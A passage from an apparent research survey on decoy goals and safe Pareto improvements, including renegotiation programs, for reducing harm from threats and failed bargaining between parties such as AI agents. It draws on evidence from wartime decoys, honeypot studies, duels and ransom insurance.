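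A third group of threateners uses one threat to press many people. Suppose Alice and three relatives would each pay 10 to save her life. A death threat could then bring Bob 40, but a threat involving a sphere that only Alice dreads would bring him 10. If her relatives had unrelated decoys, Bob would need a separate threat for each person and would have to carry out all four if everyone refused. Oesterheld and colleagues describe a similar case with three agents, in which the first agent's original threat against the second may also affect the third, but a simple decoy threat may not. They list this among the problems they have yet to solve.

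Sharing a single decoy can create the opposite problem. If a hundred strangers dreaded the same sphere, Bob could extort money from all of them by threatening to make it. Baumann proposes similar decoys for similar goals, so only people who care about Alice would mind her sphere. A brother who cares half as much about her life as about his own would mind her sphere half as much as his own. People can easily make their decoys different by using long random numbers, but making them match requires a shared convention. Someone might depart from the convention and choose a popular decoy if the people who share it are powerful enough to prohibit threats against it.

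### An experiment on threateners

Oesterheld and colleagues wrote each threat in their tests in advance, and the language model only had to respond. They propose that future work measure how much other agents can extract with each kind of threat. To settle the dispute about credibility, an experiment would also have to let threateners choose which kind to make.

In an experiment, each threatener, a person or an AI agent, could privately learn what it would cost to execute an original threat and a decoy threat, then make one of them or neither and set its own demand. Executing the original threat might cancel a real donation that the target's owner cared about, while executing the decoy threat would only destroy some of the threatener's own money. The experimenters would randomly assign each threatener a target that had no decoy, a decoy the threatener knew was genuine, or an announced decoy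 that was sometimes fake. Further versions could add an audience of future targets or let one original threat affect several people.

With costs drawn as in Baumann's example, about 76% of threats should go to a genuine decoy at m = 1 and 92% at m = 2. The proposal would be in doubt if most threateners stayed with the original threat even when they knew the decoy was genuine and cheaper, or if decoys attracted so many more threats, or such high demands, that owners lost more overall. Nobody seems to have run this experiment with coercive threats, but computer-security researchers have studied attackers who choose between real machines and honeypots, which are fake machines set up to be attacked.

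## What decoys and mock combat show

Armies and computer-security teams have used decoys against real attackers, some of whom knew decoys were in use. These attackers wanted to destroy or steal something rather than win a concession, so their behaviour is only indirect evidence about extortion. But it shows how attackers respond to wasting effort on a fake, and how much difference a warning makes. Single combat and duels resemble decoy goals in a way that military decoys don't, because both sides knew the fight was a substitute.

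### Decoy fires and airfields in the Second World War

In September 1939 the British government asked Colonel John Turner, an engineer and retired Air Ministry officer, to mislead German bombers. His "Q sites" were lights in open country that looked like airfields at night. After German bombers devastated Coventry in November 1940, he added "Starfish" sites, where crews in a bunker lit fires that imitated a burning city. These sites were about four miles from the real city and at least a mile from any other settlement, so that the bombs would fall on empty land.

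According to Keele University's *First study of its kind sheds new light*, captured German aircrew had revealed that they had orders to drop more incendiaries on any fire they saw. The British therefore waited until the first bombers had attacked the city and then lit the decoy fires for those that followed.

By the end of the war, 237 Starfish sites protected 81 towns and cities. By Turner's own estimates, which the historian Colin Dobinson later collated, they diverted 968 tons of bombs. We Are The Mighty's *That time the British burned down fake cities to fool German bombers* gives an official estimate of 730 diverted raids but notes that the exact level of success is disputed. The two figures may cover different kinds of site. If they cover the same sites, the average diverted raid dropped only 1.3 tons, less than one large bomber could carry.

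Decoys worked much better on some nights. Pen & Sword Books' description of its book *Deceiving Hitler's Bombers* cites an April 1941 attack on Portsmouth in which 144 aircraft dropped only eight bombs on the city itself. A publisher's description is likely to feature the most impressive case.

GrownUps' *Defensive Deception* gives figures for the Q sites that allow a rough comparison over time. They seem to be running totals, and subtracting each from the next gives the attacks in each period:

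| Period | Attacks on RAF stations | Attacks on Q sites | Share on Q sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1940 | 90 | 174 | 66% |
| 1941 | 270 | 185 | 41% |
| January 1942 to May 1944 | 74 | 84 | 53% |

The drop in 1941 could have happened because German crews were learning to recognise Q sites, or because of a change in tactics. The decoys still attracted about half of the attacks years after the Germans first encountered them.

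According to a wartime bulletin reproduced in Lone Sentry's *German Decoy Targets*, five German decoys around a seaport diverted more than a third of a large bomber force, even though real targets are easier to find on a coast. Photographs had clearly identified another decoy, four miles from the real target, but this did not help Allied crews find the right place in the dark, and they largely destroyed the decoy in four night attacks.

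### Hidden tanks and fake tanks in Kosovo

In 1999 NATO bombed Yugoslavia for 78 days to stop its campaign against the Albanian population of Kosovo. Yugoslav troops hid their vehicles and set out decoys, and people have disagreed ever since about how much NATO hit. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *True Blue* (2000) compares four counts:

| Source of the count | Tanks and self-propelled guns | Armoured personnel carriers | Artillery and mortars |
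|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon, June 1999 | 120 | 220 | 450 |
| NATO review, September 1999 | 93 | 153 | 389 |
| Yugoslav army, June 1999 | 13 | 6 | 27 |
| *Newsweek*, May 2000 | 14 | 18 | 20 |

NATO reviewers accepted a pilot's report only if a second source, such as cockpit video, supported it. They confirmed 1,102 strikes and found that 25 of them, about 2%, had hit decoys. In her article, Rebecca Grant, who had worked on the campaign's analysis as an Air Force consultant, took this as evidence that the count was sound. But the reviewers could not confirm about half of the pilots' reports, and some of those strikes may also have hit decoys.

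The review also left missing wrecks unexplained, since investigators found only 26 destroyed tanks and self-propelled guns on the ground. Grant argues that the Yugoslav army had about a hundred heavy transporters and more than a week to remove what it could salvage. *Disjointed War*, a study by the research organisation RAND, reports instead that the army had few such transporters, that a survey team found no drag marks, and that crews would have had little reason to risk air attack for scrap. Yugoslavia's arms-control declarations show its tank count falling from 1,025 to 1,016 over the year, but RAND warns that the figures may be inaccurate and cannot replace an inspection of the damage.

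RAND concludes that the damage was fairly modest, but does not attribute this mainly to decoys. Cloud, rough terrain, strict rules about identifying targets and the height at which pilots flew made vehicles hard to hit. Because no NATO army was attacking on the ground, Yugoslav troops could also leave their tanks under trees and travel in stolen civilian cars.

The decoys relied partly on timing. A Yugoslav official quoted in The Independent's *Liberation Of Kosovo* described firing missiles and then replacing the batteries with mock-ups, which NATO bombed after tracing the missiles to their launch site.

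Pilots adapted by bombing whatever they found. In *Attacking Fielded Forces*, Haun (2019) draws on his own 73 airstrikes over Kosovo. From above 10,000 feet he often couldn't tell a decoy from a real vehicle, and he writes that pilots did not worry much about the difference. A target that vanished when a bomb hit it had probably been a decoy. Bombs were plentiful and targets were rare, so pilots preferred wasting a few bombs to letting a tank escape. According to a critic's letter in Air & Space Forces Magazine, NATO used 956 munitions against tanks, about ten for each of the 93 hits in the official review.

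Misdirected bombs can still do harm. Haun once attacked a barn because tank tracks led to it, and when he visited the site in 2010 he learned that the tanks had left the day before. An elderly couple had moved their sheep, tractor and car into the barn and were in the adjoining house when the first bomb hit. They survived. To avoid such harm, a decoy goal would need to be separate from everything that the principal or anyone else values.

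### Plywood guns and cheap drones since 2022

Ukraine's decoys can cost far less than the weapons they attract. In the summer of 2022, wooden copies of the American HIMARS rocket launcher drew at least ten Russian cruise missiles in a few weeks, a senior Ukrainian official said in a Washington Post report reprinted by the Press Herald. Volunteers also build plywood copies of the M777 howitzer for $500 to $600 each. Russia often attacks these with Lancet drones, which cost about $35,000 each, according to the BBC's *Inflatable tanks and flat-pack guns*. One volunteer claims that a single copy has survived at least 14 Lancets, which would have cost Russia about $490,000.

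More elaborate decoys cost more but can attract more expensive weapons. In Ukrinform's *Iskander missile costs up to $4M*, Ukraine's air force spokesman, Yurii Ihnat, says a decoy vehicle that can drive costs $10,000 to $25,000, compared with up to $4 million for an Iskander missile. These figures come from people who make or use the decoys and have reason to advertise their successes.

Modern War Institute's *False Targets, Real Survivability*, written by two American air defence officers, reports that by the end of 2025 Russian officials had claimed to have destroyed as many as ten of Ukraine's Patriot air defence systems. Ukraine had received only seven batteries by October of that year and was still using Patriots. The officers attribute the mismatch to decoys, though some of the claims may have been propaganda, and a "system" may not mean a whole battery.

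Euromaidan Press' *The Times* reports that Russian operators can now distinguish traditional inflatable decoys from real equipment. The Snake Island Institute describes drone operators who check a target with several sensors, watch how it behaves and compare it with a database. Ukrainian troops have responded by making the surroundings more convincing. They add wheel ruts, ammunition crates and toilets, and they sometimes fire a real mortar and leave a fake one in its place. Patriot crews keep a team beside the decoy to move its parts and tend to it after a strike.

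Russia keeps attacking guns that may be plywood because destroying the real ones is worth the money wasted on decoys. If half of the howitzers in view are fake and each Lancet destroys whatever it hits, Russia spends an average of $70,000 for each real howitzer it destroys, and a real howitzer costs many times that amount. Even knowing that there are many decoys, Russia would stop only if they became much more common or its drones became scarce.

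Russia also sends decoy drones alongside armed Shahed drones, and Ukrainian radar can't tell them apart. Anokhin (2026), in *December 2025 Updated Analysis of Russian Shahed-type UAVs Deployment Against Ukraine*, counts 5,131 launches in December 2025, of which 2,066 (40%) were decoys and the rest were strike drones. Frontliner's *Over 8,000 drones a month* gives a similar share for large attacks. It puts the cost of a Gerbera, a common decoy, at $2,000 to $3,000, compared with $50,000 to $70,000 for a Shahed. It also reports that Russia planned to build about 60,000 attack drones and 50,000 decoys in 2026.

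Ukraine therefore knows roughly how many of the drones are decoys, but it must respond to each one as if it might be armed. Even an unarmed drone can do damage indirectly. ABC News' *Operation False Target* describes a decoy whose live camera lets Russia locate Ukrainian air defences. Russia has also mounted fake missiles on some Shaheds. Kyiv Post's *Russia Fits Fake Missiles on Shahed Drones to Mislead Ukrainian Defenses* reports that this makes interceptor crews more likely to pursue them.

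Ignoring Gerbera decoys has since become more dangerous because some now carry explosives. Ukrainian military intelligence reported in November 2026 that Russia had enlarged the drone and given it a 25-kilogram warhead. Rushton (2026) writes in *Russia adapts decoy drone for one-way attacks* that the new version can fly 1,200 kilometres and that one turned up on the Polish coast in September.

In all these wars, the decoy worked because the attacker could not tell which target was fake, and the attacker lost something by hitting it. So attackers had a strong reason to get better at recognising decoys, and they did. Bob, by contrast, knows that a platinum sphere is a decoy. If he trusts a threatener-neutral decoy, he loses nothing by choosing it and has no reason to look for a way round it. Military experience therefore can't show whether threateners would accept an honest decoy, but it suggests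 they would quickly try to get round one that left them worse off.

### What happens when attackers know about decoys

Computer-security researchers have tested the effect of a warning under controlled conditions. For *The Tularosa Study* (2019), Kimberly Ferguson-Walter and colleagues recruited more than 130 professional "red teamers", whom organisations hire to break into their networks and find weaknesses. Each tried to penetrate a test network. Some of the networks contained honeypots and some did not. The researchers also told some participants in each group that they might encounter deception. This produced four conditions:

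| | No warning | Warning |
|---|---|---|
| **No decoys** | Ordinary network | The attacker suspects decoys that don't exist |
| **Decoys** | The attacker doesn't expect decoys | The attacker expects decoys but doesn't know which machines they are |

In *Examining the Efficacy of Decoy-based and Psychological Cyber Deception* (2021), Ferguson-Walter and colleagues found that combining decoys with a warning affected attackers' progress most, compared with the ordinary network. Telling attackers about the decoys therefore didn't ruin the defence, probably because a warned attacker has to doubt the real machines as well as the fake ones, much as Ukrainian crews have to treat every incoming drone as a possible bomb.

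*The Moonraker Study* (2020), another controlled experiment by some of the same researchers, tested deception built into the computers instead of separate decoy machines. The deception prevented participants from completing a data theft and left them more confused and surprised. This supports the general claim that deception hinders skilled attackers, but the study didn't repeat the four-way comparison.

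The Tularosa result is less encouraging for decoy goals than it first appears, because the warned attackers knew only that some machines might be fake. If the researchers had labelled the decoys, a sensible attacker would have skipped them, since they held nothing worth stealing. With a decoy goal, the threatener is meant to know which goal is the decoy and has to choose it anyway.

In a closer test, researchers would label every decoy and pay attackers the same amount for breaking into a decoy or a real machine. Attackers who cared only about the payment should then have no preference, and a small bonus for choosing decoys should attract nearly all of them. If many still attacked the real machines, they would have to want something besides the payment, such as the prestige of a real break-in. In an extortion case, the payment would come from the target, so the attackers would also have to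 believe that the target would pay.

### When both sides know the fight is a substitute

In about 546 BC, Sparta and Argos both claimed the border district of Thyrea. Herodotus says they agreed to let 300 men from each side fight for it, while the main armies went home so that neither could help its champions if they were losing. By nightfall only two Argives and one Spartan were alive. The Argives ran home to announce their victory. The Spartan, Othryades, stayed on the battlefield and stripped the Argive dead of their weapons. The next day Argos claimed victory because it had more survivors, and Sparta claimed it because its man had held the field. The quarrel led to a full battle, which Sparta won after heavy losses on both sides.

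The two cities had not agreed how to decide who had won. But a clearer rule might not have been enough, since the losing city would still have had its army. Suppose two states dispute land worth 10, a battle would cost each of them 2, and the stronger has an 80% chance of winning it. Single combat costs almost nothing but gives each an even chance:

| | Battle | Single combat | Battle after losing the single combat |
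|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger state | 0.8 × 10 − 2 = 6 | 5 | 6 |
| Weaker state | 0.2 × 10 − 2 = 0 | 5 | 0 |

The stronger state prefers a battle from the start, although single combat would leave the two states better off by 4 in total. If it agrees to single combat and loses, it can gain 6 by breaking its word, though concern for its reputation or fear of the gods may stop it. The weaker state would gain nothing by breaking its word after a loss. Losers should therefore be most willing to accept the result when they expect little from a real battle.

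Single combat changes the odds, so it is not a safe Pareto improvement. In the desert dispute between Aliceland and Bobbesia, by contrast, neither country has to accept worse odds.

Ancient writers describe other such agreements, which had mixed results. In Livy's legend of the Horatii and Curiatii, three brothers fight for Rome and three for the city of Alba Longa. Rome's last surviving champion wins, and Alba accepts Roman rule. Alba's leader then betrays Rome in the next war, and Rome destroys the city. In 420 BC Argos asked Sparta for a treaty that would let either side challenge the other to fight for the border district again. Thucydides writes that the Spartans thought this foolish but agreed because they wanted the alliance. Argos then sided with Athens, and the treaty never took effect.

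Medieval princes often proposed single combat but seldom went through with it. In *The Autumn of the Middle Ages* (1919), the historian Johan Huizinga describes how Philip the Good of Burgundy challenged Humphrey, Duke of Gloucester, in 1425, to spare their people a war. Philip trained and ordered splendid equipment, but the fight never took place. A challenge made a prince look brave and merciful whether or not anyone fought, so it is poor evidence that he would have accepted defeat.

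Mock combat leaves the losing side with its army, and decoy goals have part of the same problem. Bob can't extort anything more from Alice if he kills her, but if he makes the sphere instead, he can threaten her again the next day. The basic threat game leaves this out because it ends after one threat. Alice is certainly better off alive, but extortion may be more profitable when the extortionist can return to the same target.

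Counting coup, a custom of several peoples of the North American Plains, is a weaker precedent than it may seem. A warrior won honour by touching an enemy with his hand or a stick. George Bird Grinnell, in *Coup and Scalp among the Plains Indians* (1910), explained that this could bring more honour than killing, because it required getting close to an armed enemy. However, warriors could also count coup on someone already dead, and they still killed one another in war. The custom gave them a reason to attempt a risky act that was less deadly for the enemy, but it did not oblige the enemy to give up land or horses.

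Duels had clearer rules. The two men's seconds agreed on the weapons and on when to stop, which in a duel to first blood meant the first wound. Both men showed they were not cowards by turning up and facing danger, and the original insult no longer counted. The wounded man could therefore accept the result easily, since he had usually given up nothing he would later want back.

People disagreed about how dangerous a duel had to be. In *Dueling* (1994), a study of Germany around 1900, Kevin McAleer contrasts the deadly pistol duels of German officers and students with French duels, which rarely killed anyone. Many Germans ridiculed the French duels because they thought a duel that put nobody in danger proved nothing. A decoy is open to the same objection, and a representative would have to take the decoy seriously despite it.

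Trial by battle in medieval England came closest to the arrangement that supporters of decoys propose. Parties to a land dispute sent champions to fight for them, and the party whose champion lost gave up his claim. Both sides knew that the fight replaced a private war or an endless quarrel, and a court enforced the result. Many settled before their champions met. The procedure fell out of use long before Parliament abolished it in 1819, after a man accused of murder had unexpectedly demanded it.

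The economist Peter Leeson argues in *Trial by Battle* (2011) that these trials worked like violent auctions. The party who valued the land more would spend more on good champions and was therefore more likely to win it, which Leeson counts in the system's favour. But it also means that the principals, who were in no physical danger, competed to hire the toughest representatives. Kovarik expects the owners of AI agents to do the same.

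## Whether commitments can keep demands from rising

Supporters of decoys have looked for commitments that would stop principals from demanding more or sending tougher representatives in response to a decoy, as Kovarik predicts they would. Much of this work comes from the Center on Long-Term Risk, whose 2026 research agenda covers decoys together with other safe Pareto improvements. Nobody loses by adopting such a scheme if everyone's demands stay the same. One question in the agenda is when a self-interested party would join one.

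### Three reasons to stay out

In the agenda, DiGiovanni lists three risks that might deter a party. Suppose Aliceland and Bobbesia are dividing some land, and Aliceland is willing to join a scheme that makes failed talks less harmful.

- Bobbesia joins as well, but demands 60% of the land instead of 50%, because a clash would now do it little harm.
- Bobbesia stays out and demands more from Aliceland than it would from a country that had also stayed out. It might, for example, take Aliceland's interest in the scheme as a sign of fear.
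- Both countries want a scheme but insist on different ones. Aliceland has the stronger army and accepts only a lottery weighted by each side's chance of winning a war, while Bobbesia accepts only an even lottery.

Aliceland can deal with the first risk by joining only if Bobbesia's demand does not rise as a result. This condition doesn't address the second risk, because a country that doesn't want to join has no reason to meet it. The third risk is a return of the original quarrel in a new form.

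### What counts as a higher demand

To apply that condition, Aliceland needs to know what Bobbesia would have demanded otherwise. DiGiovanni defines this in two ways. A party's demand has participation independence if the party would have made the same demand had the other side not joined. It has foreknowledge independence if the party would have made the same demand had it known in advance that the other side would not join.

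The two definitions come apart in an example from the agenda, in which a party expects the other side to join and has fixed its demand on that basis:

| Situation | Demand |
|---|---|
| The other side joins, as expected | 60% |
| The other side unexpectedly stays out | 60% |
| The party knew beforehand that the other side would stay out | 50% |

The first two rows match, so the demand has participation independence. The first and third rows differ, so it lacks foreknowledge independence.

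The argument for requiring participation independence is simple. If Bobbesia will demand 60% whether or not Aliceland joins, Aliceland doesn't weaken its bargaining position by joining, and it suffers less if the talks fail. DiGiovanni finds the argument for foreknowledge independence less clear but reports that some researchers consider it important. Without it, designers who are counting on a scheme might raise an AI system's demand to 60%. The system would then also demand 60% from rivals that reject the scheme, and might end up in a real war that a demand of 50% would have avoided.

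The two promises that Kovarik and Shah discussed differ in much the same way. A caravan that resists both toy guns and real guns has participation independence, while Shah's promise is close to foreknowledge independence.

Participation independence is also easier to check, at least when a computer program does the bargaining and its owner wrote it without knowing whether the other side would join. An inspector could run the program against a partner that has joined and one that hasn't, then compare the demands. But this kind of test can't show what the owner would have written if she had expected everyone to stay out. DiGiovanni calls both definitions provisional.

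### Programs that renegotiate

*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) studies parties that bargain through computer programs able to read each other's code. Such programs can still end up in conflict. In the paper's example, two AI assistants are arranging a meeting for their owners. The first owner gets a payoff of 3 from the first time slot and 1 from the second, and the other owner gets the reverse. A third slot gives each owner 1, and both get 0 if they don't meet.

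Suppose each owner expects the other's program to give way only to a program that always insists on its owner's favourite slot. So both owners submit such programs, and the meeting never happens. Each program can detect the problem in the other's code, but neither contains an instruction for dealing with it.

A renegotiation program contains one. It starts with whatever program the owner would have used anyway, called the default, and adds these steps:

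1. Check whether the other side's program also renegotiates. If it doesn't, follow the default.
2. If it does, work out what would happen if both sides followed their defaults.
3. If the result would be wasteful, propose an outcome that is at least as good for everyone.
4. If the other side proposes the same outcome, carry it out. Otherwise, follow the default.

With these steps, the two assistants could agree on the third slot.

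DiGiovanni's agenda applies the method to a much more serious dispute. Two agents, A and B, negotiate over the values of a superintelligent AI system that will succeed them. By default, A demands a 50% share whatever happens, while B demands 80% and triggers a doomsday device if A refuses. The demands total 130%, so B triggers the device.

If both agents use renegotiation programs, A still demands 50% and B still demands 80%. When they fail to agree, both programs propose that each side try to take over without using a doomsday device. The proposals match, so the agents fight without the device. This is a modest improvement, since one side may still lose everything, but neither agent had to lower its demand or accept the other's idea of a fair share.

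DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, each party will be willing to add these steps to its program. If the other side doesn't renegotiate, or proposes a different outcome, the program acts as it would have without them. If the proposals match, both sides do at least as well as before. The party must be sure that nobody will treat it worse because its program contains the extra steps.

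### What the fallback guarantees

The third risk is that the proposals don't match, in which case the steps above fail. The main theorem in the 2024 paper partly solves this problem. In *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining*, a less technical account of the result, Macé and colleagues use the example of a territory worth 100. Aliceland and Bobbesia can divide it in any way, but they would each lose 50 in a war. The worst peaceful settlement for either country is to give up the whole territory and get 0. Under the theorem's assumptions, neither country ends up with less than 0.

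More generally, each party gets at least as much as it would in its least favourite efficient outcome. An outcome is efficient if no change would help one party without hurting another. DiGiovanni and colleagues call this set of minimum payoffs the Pareto meet minimum.

Each program lists all the outcomes it would accept instead of a clash. If the lists overlap, a rule that both sides have agreed on picks one of the shared outcomes. When the default would lead to war, Aliceland's program adds every outcome that gives Bobbesia exactly 0 and Aliceland 0 or more. Bobbesia's program adds every outcome that gives Aliceland exactly 0 and Bobbesia 0 or more. Both lists therefore include (0, 0), in which neither country gains anything from the territory but there is no war, however much the rest of the lists differ.

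Each program can see the other's list and adjust its own. This matters because an outcome that would save Aliceland from war with one opponent might replace a better outcome it could have reached with another. DiGiovanni and colleagues also argue that the parties have no reason to quarrel over the rule for picking a shared outcome, because a party that dislikes the rule can change its list to get the same result.

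Aliceland's fallback gives Bobbesia 0 because a more generous one would reward Bobbesia for refusing. Suppose Aliceland demands the whole territory, with a fallback that gives Bobbesia 30. Bobbesia gets 0 if it gives in and 30 if it refuses, so it refuses. With a fallback of 0, it gets 0 either way.

DiGiovanni and colleagues also prove that renegotiation cannot guarantee more than this minimum, even over many rounds. Each country may expect the other to make a very generous offer in the last round and so make only tiny concessions until then. In that case, the two finish barely above (0, 0).

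The guarantee is most valuable when conflict would be much worse than surrender. It would rule out a war that destroyed both sides, provided that each would rather give in to any demand than be destroyed. In the basic threat game, with R = 10 and T = 100, the target could be sure of losing no more than 10. The guarantee is less useful to two countries that could have shared 100, because it still allows both to end up with nothing.

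The theorem is about renegotiation programs and does not directly show that anyone would choose a decoy. Renegotiation only changes what happens after talks fail, so neither party needs a new goal. One of the paper's authors, in a comment on the revised version of Macé and colleagues' account, *Update for readers*, expects a similar argument to work for decoys, but with different assumptions.

### The assumptions behind the guarantee

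The argument assumes that the parties choose their programs independently. Neither can announce a commitment first to influence the other, which excludes commitment races, and neither treats its own choice as evidence of what the other will choose. Two AI systems built from the same model might have good reason to treat their choices as evidence about each other. DiGiovanni reports that, in unpublished work, the core of the argument seems to hold without the independence assumption, but says this result needs more careful checking. Macé and colleagues mention in the original version of their account that the sequential case requires stronger assumptions about the parties' beliefs.

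Aliceland must also believe that outsiders won't punish it for joining. DiGiovanni argues that Aliceland can withhold the fallback from anyone who bargains harder against members of the scheme. Bobbesia would then gain little by bargaining harder, because it would lose the fallback that made this safe. This assumes that Bobbesia bases its demand on a detailed reading of Aliceland's program. James Faville and Lukas Finnveden, who commented on the work, point out that Bobbesia might deliberately avoid such a reading for fear that Aliceland would exploit it. It might check only whether Aliceland uses such schemes at all and demand more if it does, in which case Aliceland's conditions would have no effect.

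The parties must also be able to verify how each other's programs would have responded to programs that nobody submitted. Otherwise Aliceland can't tell whether Bobbesia's demand of 60% is its usual demand or one it makes only to members. DiGiovanni's idea of verifying only that an AI system has acquired a decoy goal might make this check unnecessary.

The theorem also assumes that everyone knows everyone else's payoffs. Macé and colleagues think extending it to private information would be straightforward, using commitments that reveal such information under certain conditions. The extension matters for cases like Baumann's threat game, where threats are carried out because targets don't know what a threatener would lose by following through.

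Finnveden also found a flaw in the paper's second algorithm, which produces the guarantee. The algorithm offers the fallback to any opponent that uses the same general type of program, however aggressively that opponent renegotiates. Suppose Bobbesia could get 50 in renegotiation by accepting an even split, or insist on the whole territory. If insisting might lead to war, it is worthwhile only if Aliceland is more than two-thirds likely to give in. If the fallback limits the worst result to 0, a chance of just over one-half is enough.

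The theorem still follows from its assumptions, but the flaw makes one of them harder to believe. The theorem assumes Aliceland is certain that adding the fallback won't make Bobbesia's list less favourable to Aliceland, but the fallback gives Bobbesia a reason to shorten its list. The proposed repair is for Aliceland to offer the fallback only if Bobbesia doesn't shorten its list in response. DiGiovanni thinks the repair looks straightforward but still needs formal checking. In the comment in *Update for readers*, the paper's author calls it promising but is not very confident that it works. Macé and colleagues originally described the theorem's assumptions about beliefs as mild, but since July 2026 they have described them in their account as "arguably strong".

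### How a safe fallback can leave both sides worse off

Even if the repair works, it would only stop Bobbesia from treating members of the scheme worse than other countries. Bobbesia could still demand more from everyone.

A simplified version of the territory dispute shows how much this could matter. Suppose each country either demands everything or proposes an even split. If both propose a split, each gets 50. If only one demands everything, the other gives way and gets 0, while the first gets 100. If both demand everything, they go to war and each ends up with −50.

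When each country demands everything half the time, neither can do better by changing how often it does so. Demanding everything averages 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 50 = 25, and proposing a split also averages 0.5 × 50 + 0.5 × 0 = 25.

With the fallback, if both countries demand everything, the result is (0, 0) instead of war. Demanding everything is then never worse than proposing a split, and it is better whenever the other country might give way. If both countries reason like this, both demand everything.

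| | How often each country demands everything | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| No fallback | Half the time | 25 |
| Fallback, with demands unchanged | Half the time | 37.5 |
| Fallback, with demands adjusted to it | Always | 0 |

The last row satisfies participation independence, because each country chooses its demand without knowing whether the other has joined. It also satisfies the theorem's guarantee, since neither country gets less than 0. Neither country gains by dropping the fallback alone, because it would then lose 50 in a war. Yet both would be better off if nobody had invented the scheme. With foreknowledge independence, they would be in the middle row. This is a more definite reason to require foreknowledge independence than the one DiGiovanni offers.

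A more modest scheme doesn't avoid the problem. If it only halved the harm of war, from 50 to 25, each country would demand everything two-thirds of the time and have an average payoff of about 17. But these calculations assume that each country correctly judges how likely the other is to demand everything. If overconfidence would have led both to demand everything anyway, the fallback spares each of them a loss of 50. Supporters of these schemes mainly worry about such mistakes.

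A fallback can also encourage threats. In the basic threat game, the threatener's least favourite efficient outcome is the one in which it gets nothing, so the fallback would spare it the loss C from carrying out a threat. If R and C are both 10, a threatener without the fallback won't make a threat when refusal is at least 50% likely. With the fallback, it has a reason to make one if there is any chance that the target will pay. A threatener-neutral decoy avoids this problem because the threatener still loses C when the target refuses. The remaining danger is that the target will refuse more often.

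### Better than the default, but not than every alternative

Another problem is the gap Oesterheld identified in the justification for decoys. Even if a scheme is better for everyone than some default, the parties may still choose a different option.

In the desert dispute, for example, Aliceland could propose that both countries send unarmed leaders, but that only Bobbesia's leader fear a clash, while its own leader knows a clash is harmless. Aliceland's leader would then always do better by demanding the desert, and Bobbesia's by giving way, so Aliceland would get 2 and Bobbesia 0. Aliceland may prefer this to the original scheme, in which both leaders fear a clash and it might get only 1 or 0. Bobbesia would prefer the reverse arrangement, in which only Aliceland's leader fears a clash. Oesterheld and Conitzer's proof gives neither country a reason to give up the arrangement it prefers.

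DiGiovanni suggests closing the gap by looking for a change that improves on every strategy a party might consider, not just on one default. Renegotiation programs are an attempt at this. If Aliceland decides on a lopsided arrangement, it can add renegotiation steps to that arrangement too, in case Bobbesia's plan clashes with it. No strategy is treated as the default, and the parties can benefit without first giving up their preferred plans.

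This approach helps with Oesterheld's question but does not solve the problem of rising demands. Each party can improve whichever strategy it chooses, but knowing this may affect which strategy it chooses. Another idea, which Oesterheld calls "decision factorization", is for a party to decide in stages, settling on a decoy before it considers any other commitment.

### Why the decoy may have to come first

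The order in which a target adopts a decoy and chooses a policy matters because a decoy changes how the target judges its other choices. Suppose again that R = 10 and T = 100, and that the target expects a threatener to carry out its threats with probability 0.12. If the target adopts the decoy first, it counts a refusal as an average loss of 12, which is more than R, so it decides to pay. If it chooses its policy first and plans to add the decoy later, it counts a refusal as harmless and commits to never paying. The target ends up with a decoy either way, but in the second case a threatener who knows about the commitment has no reason to threaten the decoy.

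Foreknowledge independence makes this order more important. An agent without the decoy can satisfy participation independence just by sticking to one demand, even if it chose a high demand because it expected the decoy to protect it. But that demand would not satisfy foreknowledge independence.

AI developers may find this order hard to follow. Training can affect how readily a system concedes and what it regards as a fair offer, so developers may settle part of its bargaining policy before they consider decoys. DiGiovanni asks which of these decisions developers would have to leave to a successor that already has the decoy. Leaving more decisions to the successor gives developers less control over how it bargains on their behalf.

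Putting the decoy first also creates some of the pressure to act early that makes commitment races dangerous. However, a party that commits early to a decoy has not yet demanded anything, so its commitment can't clash with someone else's demand. DiGiovanni notes that waiting has dangers too, since a party that waits may lose the chance to use a scheme if it turns out to be harder to give parties a reason to join after one of them has committed.

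### Results that would settle the dispute

Supporters first need a corrected version of the 2024 theorem, with a fallback that Bobbesia cannot exploit by shortening its list. They also need to extend it to parties that commit at different times, without assuming that outsiders are harmless. A similar theorem for decoys would be even more useful if the other side only had to verify the change of goal.

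The simplified territory game is a counterexample to the claim that participation independence always protects the parties. Supporters would have to show that the disputes they worry about differ from this game, or find a way for parties to prove that they have foreknowledge independence. Critics could strengthen their case by showing that outsiders with realistic, limited information do better by demanding more from members of a scheme.

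An experiment could measure how much demands rise. Researchers would ask people to choose either a demand or an AI agent to bargain for them, with real money at stake. One group would have no fallback, a second would learn about the fallback only after choosing, and a third would know about it from the start. The difference in demands between the second and third groups would show how far people depart from foreknowledge independence. If the third group earned more than the first, the scheme would be worth having despite the higher demands, but if it earned less, Kovarik's objection would be decisive for disputes of that kind.

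## What ransom insurance shows about moral hazard

Nobody has measured how much demands rise when a decoy makes failed talks less harmful. The closest evidence comes from insurance against kidnapping and computer extortion, which also reduces the harm of coercion, at least for the buyer. If reducing that harm leads to moral hazard, insured people and companies should receive more threats than uninsured ones, or concede more when threatened.

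### A break-even sum

An example shows how large these effects would have to be to cancel the benefit of a decoy. Suppose half of all threats win a concession of 10, threateners carry out another 5%, each doing 100 of harm to the target, and the rest come to nothing. The target then loses an average of 0.5 × 10 + 0.05 × 100 = 10 per threat. A decoy that absorbs 90% of the harm from executed threats reduces this loss to 5 + 0.5 = 5.5.

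The next table gives the target's average loss for each threat it used to receive:

| | Concessions | Executed threats | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No decoy | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Decoy, nothing else changes | 5 | 0.5 | 5.5 |
| Decoy, 82% more threats | 9.1 | 0.9 | 10 |
| Decoy, concessions 90% larger | 9.5 | 0.5 | 10 |
| Decoy, threats and concessions both up 37% | 9.3 | 0.7 | 10 |

Carrying out threats more often would undermine the decoy much less than extra threats or bigger concessions would, because each threat carried out now causes the target an average loss of only 10. Even if threateners carried out every threat that the target refused, the total would only return to 10.

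When executed threats do more harm, threats can increase more before they cancel the decoy's benefit. If an executed threat caused a loss of 1,000 instead of 100 and concessions stayed at 10, the average loss per threat would be 55 without the decoy and 10 with it, so threats would have to increase by 450% to cancel the gain. In practice, threateners who could do that much harm would probably demand more than 10.

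### Cover for ransoms and cover for damage

In the basic threat game, insurance can reduce the target's share of the concession R, of the harm T, or of both. With R = 10 and T = 100, a policy that covers 80% of a loss has these effects:

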